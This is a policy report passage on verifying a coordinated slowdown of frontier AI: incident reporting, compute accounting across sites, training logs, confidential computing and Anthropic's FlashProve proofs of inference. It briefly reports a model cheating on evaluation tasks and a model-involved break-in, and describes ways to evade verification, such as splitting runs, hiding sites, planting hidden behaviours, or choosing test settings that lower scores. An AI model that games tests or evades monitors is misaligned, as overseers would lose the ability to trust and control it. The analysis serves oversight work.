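The deadlines also depend on the lab noticing the incident. OpenAI did not find the Medicare break-in for 54 days, and a deadline that starts with discovery would not have begun in that time. A lab that monitors its models poorly can therefore comply with the law and still report very late. And these reports go to public authorities, so a company that a model has attacked may hear nothing unless the lab or the authority warns it.

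None of the three sets of rules requires a testing supplier to report, because all of them place the duty on the company that develops or provides the model. Ordinary data breach laws mostly don't either, because they place the duty on the organisation that was holding the lost data. In the Irregular case, that would have been the victim, and a victim can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

A supplier's delay also postpones the lab's deadline. Suppose a supplier finds a fault on 1 March and tells the lab on 10 April. If the lab has 15 days to report a fault after learning of it, its deadline is 25 April, 55 days after the supplier found the fault. A contract that gave the supplier two days to tell the lab would reduce this to 17 days.

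## Can rivals and governments check what happens at sites they do not control?

Incident reports depend on a lab's honesty about its own sites. An agreed slowdown of AI development would depend on that honesty even more, because a lab that secretly carried on while its rivals waited could gain a lead.

In 2026, two of the leading labs spoke in favour of slowing down. In August Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". A month later its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Every frontier lab would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He called the evaluators the key to making any commitment verifiable. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier",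 according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express.

In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) made the proposals more specific by outlining a law with speed limits on AI that builds its own successors. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains that a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and postponed pre-training its next model from November to January.

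### What a verifier needs to know

Each promise requires different evidence:

| Promise | What a verifier has to find out |
|---|---|
| No training run above a set amount of computing | How much computing each site did, and for which run |
| No pre-training of the next model before January | Whether any chips are training a model that the lab has not declared |
| A 14-day wait before a new model helps build its successor | When the model was ready, and which model the lab's researchers used each day |
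| Tests before release | Which tests the model took, and whether customers get the same model |

Labs could break such an agreement by accident if they differ on which stages of training count. Suppose the limit is 10²⁶ operations, and a lab uses 8 × 10²⁵ for pre-training and 4 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The lab is over the limit if both stages count, but not if only pre-training does. Kryś and colleagues describe the thresholds in several regulatory frameworks as counting pre-training. Epoch AI, however, expects much of a future 10-gigawatt cluster's work to be reinforcement learning and synthetic data generation. A shared definition would prevent the misunderstanding, but it wouldn't stop a lab from hiding a run.

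The evidence also has to arrive in time. METR's study of the pace of Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, so a similar study of a 14-day wait would finish long after the wait was over. It could embarrass a lab that had broken its promise to wait, but it would come too late to stop the breach. Evaluators who work inside the lab have a better chance of noticing a breach while it can still be stopped.

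### What one site no longer reveals

A rule based on the amount of computing used in a training run applies in principle wherever the chips are. It was easier to enforce when a run used one building, because the building's power use and number of chips set an upper limit on the size of the run. When several sites share a run, the figures for any one site no longer show how large the whole run could be.

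A lab could rent capacity from four cloud companies and perform 3 × 10²⁵ operations at each. The whole run would exceed a threshold of 10²⁶, but each cloud company would see a job well below it. Kryś and colleagues call this compute structuring, and low-communication training makes it more practical.

The exchanges between sites still leave traces that a cloud company could detect by watching how much data a customer's chips send, and to which addresses. But the machines in INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only about every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues point out that a developer could lengthen the interval further to disguise the pattern. The four cloud companies would also have to share information about a customer, which competitors rarely do. Kryś and colleagues think that work on identifying cloud customers and monitoring their workloads is progressing too slowly to deal with the risk.

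A training run spread over several sites is easier to oversee when one company owns them all, because a regulator can order that company to list its sites and, if necessary, stop the run. With many small owners, there may be nobody to give that order to, and a network that automatically replaces departing machines could keep training after a government had closed some of them. For now this matters little to a slowdown at the frontier, because open runs of this kind are still far smaller than frontier runs and their organisers still control some essential part.

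Even a complete count of chips wouldn't show what they were being used for, because the same chips can train a model or answer customers' questions. Power use gives a clue. Epoch AI notes that it is fairly predictable during training and fluctuates much more when a site serves customers. This difference would be harder to see at a site that did both.

### Can a lab hide a frontier run?

The largest runs would be hard to hide even if they were split across many sites. In Epoch AI's plan for a 10-gigawatt run over 23 sites, each site uses between 300 and 800 megawatts. The smallest would hold about 110,000 GPUs, roughly as many as OpenAI reported using for Astra. A site of that size needs permits, cooling and either a large grid connection or its own power station, so a government that looked for these sites would probably find them.

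This argument is much weaker for smaller runs. By Epoch AI's figures, the 10-gigawatt cluster would perform 5 × 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. At the same efficiency, a run the size of Grok 4, the largest when Epoch AI made its estimate in 2025, would need 100 megawatts, which a developer could split among ten 10-megawatt sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Illinois's audit law, would need only 20 megawatts. Governments that watch for giant building sites could therefore enforce a limit near the current frontier but might miss a run that matched the leading labs' runs from a year or two earlier.

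Hidden sites still need chips, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. Kryś and colleagues therefore argue that export controls remain useful, and suggest extending them to cover the networking equipment inside servers and the speed of the chips' memory.

### Four ways to support a claim

A lab that has declared its sites can use technical methods to support its claims about them. The lab is the prover, and the outside body that checks the claims is the verifier. Most methods begin with a commitment, in which the lab gives the verifier a short fingerprint of a file. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the file, but if the lab later substitutes a different one, the verifier will see that the fingerprint doesn't match.

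| Method | What the lab commits to | What the verifier recomputes | What can stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log with spot checks | Code, data and saved copies of the model | Randomly chosen stretches of training | Everything outside those stretches |
| Proof of training data | The dataset and the order of use | The model's error on the claimed data at different times | Most of the data |
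| Confidential computing | The program on the machine | The program's fingerprint | Weights, data and test questions |
| Proof of inference | The model's weights | A short mathematical check | The weights |

### Replaying parts of a training run

A training log lets a verifier check a run without repeating all of it:

1. Before training, the lab commits to its code, its data and the order in which it will use them.
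2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the model and sends the verifier the fingerprint.
3. Afterwards, the verifier picks some stretches between saved copies at random.
4. The verifier starts from the copy at the beginning of each stretch, repeats the training and compares the result with the copy at the end.

Suppose the log has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 60 of them, which takes 6% of the original computing. The verifier has a 99.8% chance of finding at least one falsified stretch if the lab falsified 100, but only a 6% chance if it falsified one. Spot checks can expose a lab that misreported a large part of its training, but they will usually miss a short episode in which somebody taught the model a hidden behaviour.

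The comparison also has to allow for rounding differences between chips, as the checks on open training runs do, and a dishonest lab could hide small changes within that allowance. If the sites train at their own pace, the verifier needs an event record like the one in Decoupled DiLoCo. This record might make verification easier, since the verifier could use it to replay one site's steps without the other sites.

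The greater obstacle is secrecy. To repeat a stretch of training, the verifier needs the model's weights and some of its training data, which are among a lab's most valuable secrets. Verifiers could do the work on the lab's premises, but they would then have to be sure the lab hadn't tampered with the machines.

A log also doesn't cover what the chips did outside the declared run. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips, and its logs account for 90% of their time over 100 days. The missing 10% could be enough time to run 10,000 chips on a secret project for all 100 days, or it could be time lost to ordinary breakdowns. In Google's simulation of a cluster with 150,000 chips, simple lockstep training lost 28% of the chips' time, so an honest lab could have more unaccounted time than a dishonest one.

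### Checking the training data

A government may want to know whether a model's training data included, for example, dangerous biology papers or the questions from an agreed test. A log with a commitment to the dataset is a starting point, but the lab might have committed to one dataset and trained on another.

A verifier can test whether a lab trained on the data it claims, because a model predicts a text better shortly after training on it. The verifier takes the copies of the model saved before and after a stretch of training and measures each copy's error on the data the lab says it used in between. If the error falls about as much on other, similar text, the lab probably didn't use the data it claimed. The test takes much less computing than repeating the training, since the model only has to process the text. Templar's Gauntlet uses the same effect to detect copying.

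Showing that a lab left something out of its training data is harder. A test of 1,000 questions with 200 tokens each contains 200,000 tokens, or 0.000002% of a training set of 10 trillion tokens. A random sample of the training set would almost certainly miss the questions. The verifier would need a program that searches the whole dataset on the lab's machines and reports only whether it found a match. If somebody had reworded the questions, a simple search would miss them too.

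### Confidential computing

Confidential computing relies on special hardware instead of repeated calculations. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software and signs the fingerprint with the key, a step called attestation. The verifier confirms the signature with the manufacturer and compares the fingerprint with the agreed program's. The machine receives the keys to the encrypted weights or data only if the two fingerprints match.

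*AViD Workshop 2026*, the page of a workshop on verifying AI, notes that modern processors and some AI chips already have these features. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes using them so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read customers' data, which also helps protect the model's weights. The chips still run the ordinary program, so this method should slow them down far less than a cryptographic proof would.

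The main weakness is that the building's owner has physical access to the hardware. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a company blog post, the protection Nvidia declares for its H100 chips doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks. A lab that rents machines from a competitor may accept this, because the competitor would risk a lawsuit and the loss of a large contract by taking a chip apart. The protection is less reassuring when the owner is the party being checked, because a government that wanted to conceal a training run would have the machines, the specialists and as much time as it needed.

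Both sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. China might not accept an attestation that depends on a key installed by an American company, and the United States might not accept one from a Chinese chip.

#### Tests in which both sides keep their secrets

Outside evaluators often test a model by sending questions to the lab's servers, without seeing the weights. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models this way. But the lab being evaluated could record the questions and use them for training.

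Confidential computing could hide the lab's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's questions from the lab. Each would send its data, encrypted, to a sealed machine, where a program that both had inspected would run the test and release only the score. The lab would have to make sure that the output was too small to leak the weights. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries less than 7 bits of information, while a model with 12 billion parameters takes up about 192 billion bits.

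The drawback is that nobody could read the model's answers. METR detected GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating by examining its runs, and a sealed test that released only a score would have hidden it. The arrangement therefore suits questions with clear answers better than long tasks for agents.

### FlashProve and proofs of inference

A cryptographic proof of inference shows that a particular model produced a particular answer, without requiring trust in the hardware. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the firm StarkWare. FlashProve uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that someone did a calculation correctly. The proof reveals nothing about the secret numbers involved.

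The provider first commits to the model's weights. After answering a request, it generates a proof, which the customer checks against the commitment. If the provider has substituted a cheaper model, the check fails. An evaluator, which otherwise has to trust the provider, could use the same method to confirm that customers get the model it tested.

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements:

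| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Generating a proof | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 |
| Size of the proof for 1,024 tokens | 18.78 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 on one |
| Overhead compared with ordinary use | About 72 times the GPU time, or 94 under the heaviest load |

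Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, report that existing systems take hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of parameters. They propose a faster check, in which the provider commits to all the intermediate results of the calculation and then reveals a few that the verifier picks at random. On Llama 2 7B, this reduced the provider's work from minutes to milliseconds. The method is fast enough for everyday use, but its guarantee is weaker, because checking only a few results can miss a small change, so a provider could lie undetected.

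Sampling could also make FlashProve practical. If a provider had to prove one request in 1,000, and learned which one only after answering, the overhead would fall to between 7% and 9%. For a million requests, the 1,000 proofs would almost certainly expose a provider that had used the wrong model for 1% of them.

#### Weaknesses of the prototype

FlashProve works with a simplified version of Llama 4 Maverick that stores its weights in 4 bits and calculates with whole numbers. Ordinary services use a different kind of arithmetic, and the two versions don't always choose the same next token. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the simplified model's choices from beginning to end.

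The two versions may still behave similarly. If they chose the same token 98% of the time, only about 2% of 200-token replies would match throughout. But a provider that wanted to prove exact matches would have to serve the simplified version to its customers. FlashProve can also accept replies that depart from the model's first choice, but this gives weaker assurance about where the text came from.

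The mathematical guarantees don't cover all of the software. Anthropic's team used Lean, a program for checking proofs, to establish the security of the protocol and of a slow verifier. The fast verifier has no such guarantee, though it agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code all match. Outsiders can examine the team's code, whereas noze found in August that nobody outside the start-up Attestable could re-run the benchmarks published for Attestable's own inference proofs.

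Anthropic has published FlashProve as an unmaintained research prototype and has announced no plan to use it in Claude. Even without regulation, it may have a reason to adopt such a method, because the proofs would also reveal tampering with the model by an intruder or a dishonest employee.

#### What it would add to a slowdown

Anthropic suggests that proofs of inference could help verify compliance with pacing rules. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* explains that a regulator could, for example, demand proof that a company serves only approved models, without seeing the weights or the hardware.

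That would help with rules about what customers receive, but much less with the 14-day wait. A lab that broke the wait would use its new model internally, and it could choose not to generate proofs for that work. Even if the lab proved that every answer to customers came from the old model, the regulator still would not know which model the lab's own researchers were using. Embedded evaluators could look at the lab's internal records or talk to the researchers, so they are more useful than FlashProve for this promise.

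### Undeclared sites

All four methods provide evidence about computing that a lab has declared. A lab with ten sites could declare nine, prove everything that happened there and run a secret project at the tenth.

A verifier could look for the missing site by comparing the number of chips a lab has bought with the number at its declared sites. Suppose the lab has bought 500,000 of the chips in Epoch AI's plan and the verifier counts 480,000. The other 20,000 may be broken or in a warehouse. If they are running, they could perform about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, nearly three times the Illinois threshold. The count would have to be accurate to within about 1.5% to rule out a run above that threshold, and it would miss any chips the lab rented through another company.

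Renting chips also makes it harder to check compliance across borders, because a developer can use chips remotely in another country. According to Diario TI, Amodei wants limits on China's remote access to data centres as well as controls on chip exports. Such limits might slow Chinese labs even without an agreement, but they wouldn't let either government inspect the other's sites. The incident hotline between the two countries, which Amodei welcomed, depends on each side being willing to report.

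Embedded evaluators may notice signs of an undeclared site, such as a team that has stopped using the usual machines. Embedding evaluators in China would be much harder than placing METR staff at Anthropic, since any outsider with employee-like access to a national AI project could be a spy. Governments would probably have to rely more on chip records, power use and their own intelligence services, with cryptographic proofs for the sites both sides had declared.

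### Proofs about the wrong test

A proof can confirm that a model took a test and got a certain score, but not that the test measures what matters. This limitation would matter more under Amodei's preferred rules. He would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, rather than limit computing power, and would let an expert agency set the thresholds. Diario TI notes that he proposes no specific values for them.

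There is a good argument for capability thresholds, since the amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do. But computing is easier to count, and if a high score on a capability test could block a model, its lab would prefer test settings that produce a low one.

Changing only the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score at low reasoning effort from 17.5% to 98%. If a regulatory threshold were set at 50%, a lab could choose the less favourable harness, score well below the threshold and supply a valid cryptographic proof of that result. The agency checking compliance would therefore have to choose the settings itself and search for the highest score the model could reach. It would need help from the lab, which would prefer that the agency not find that score.
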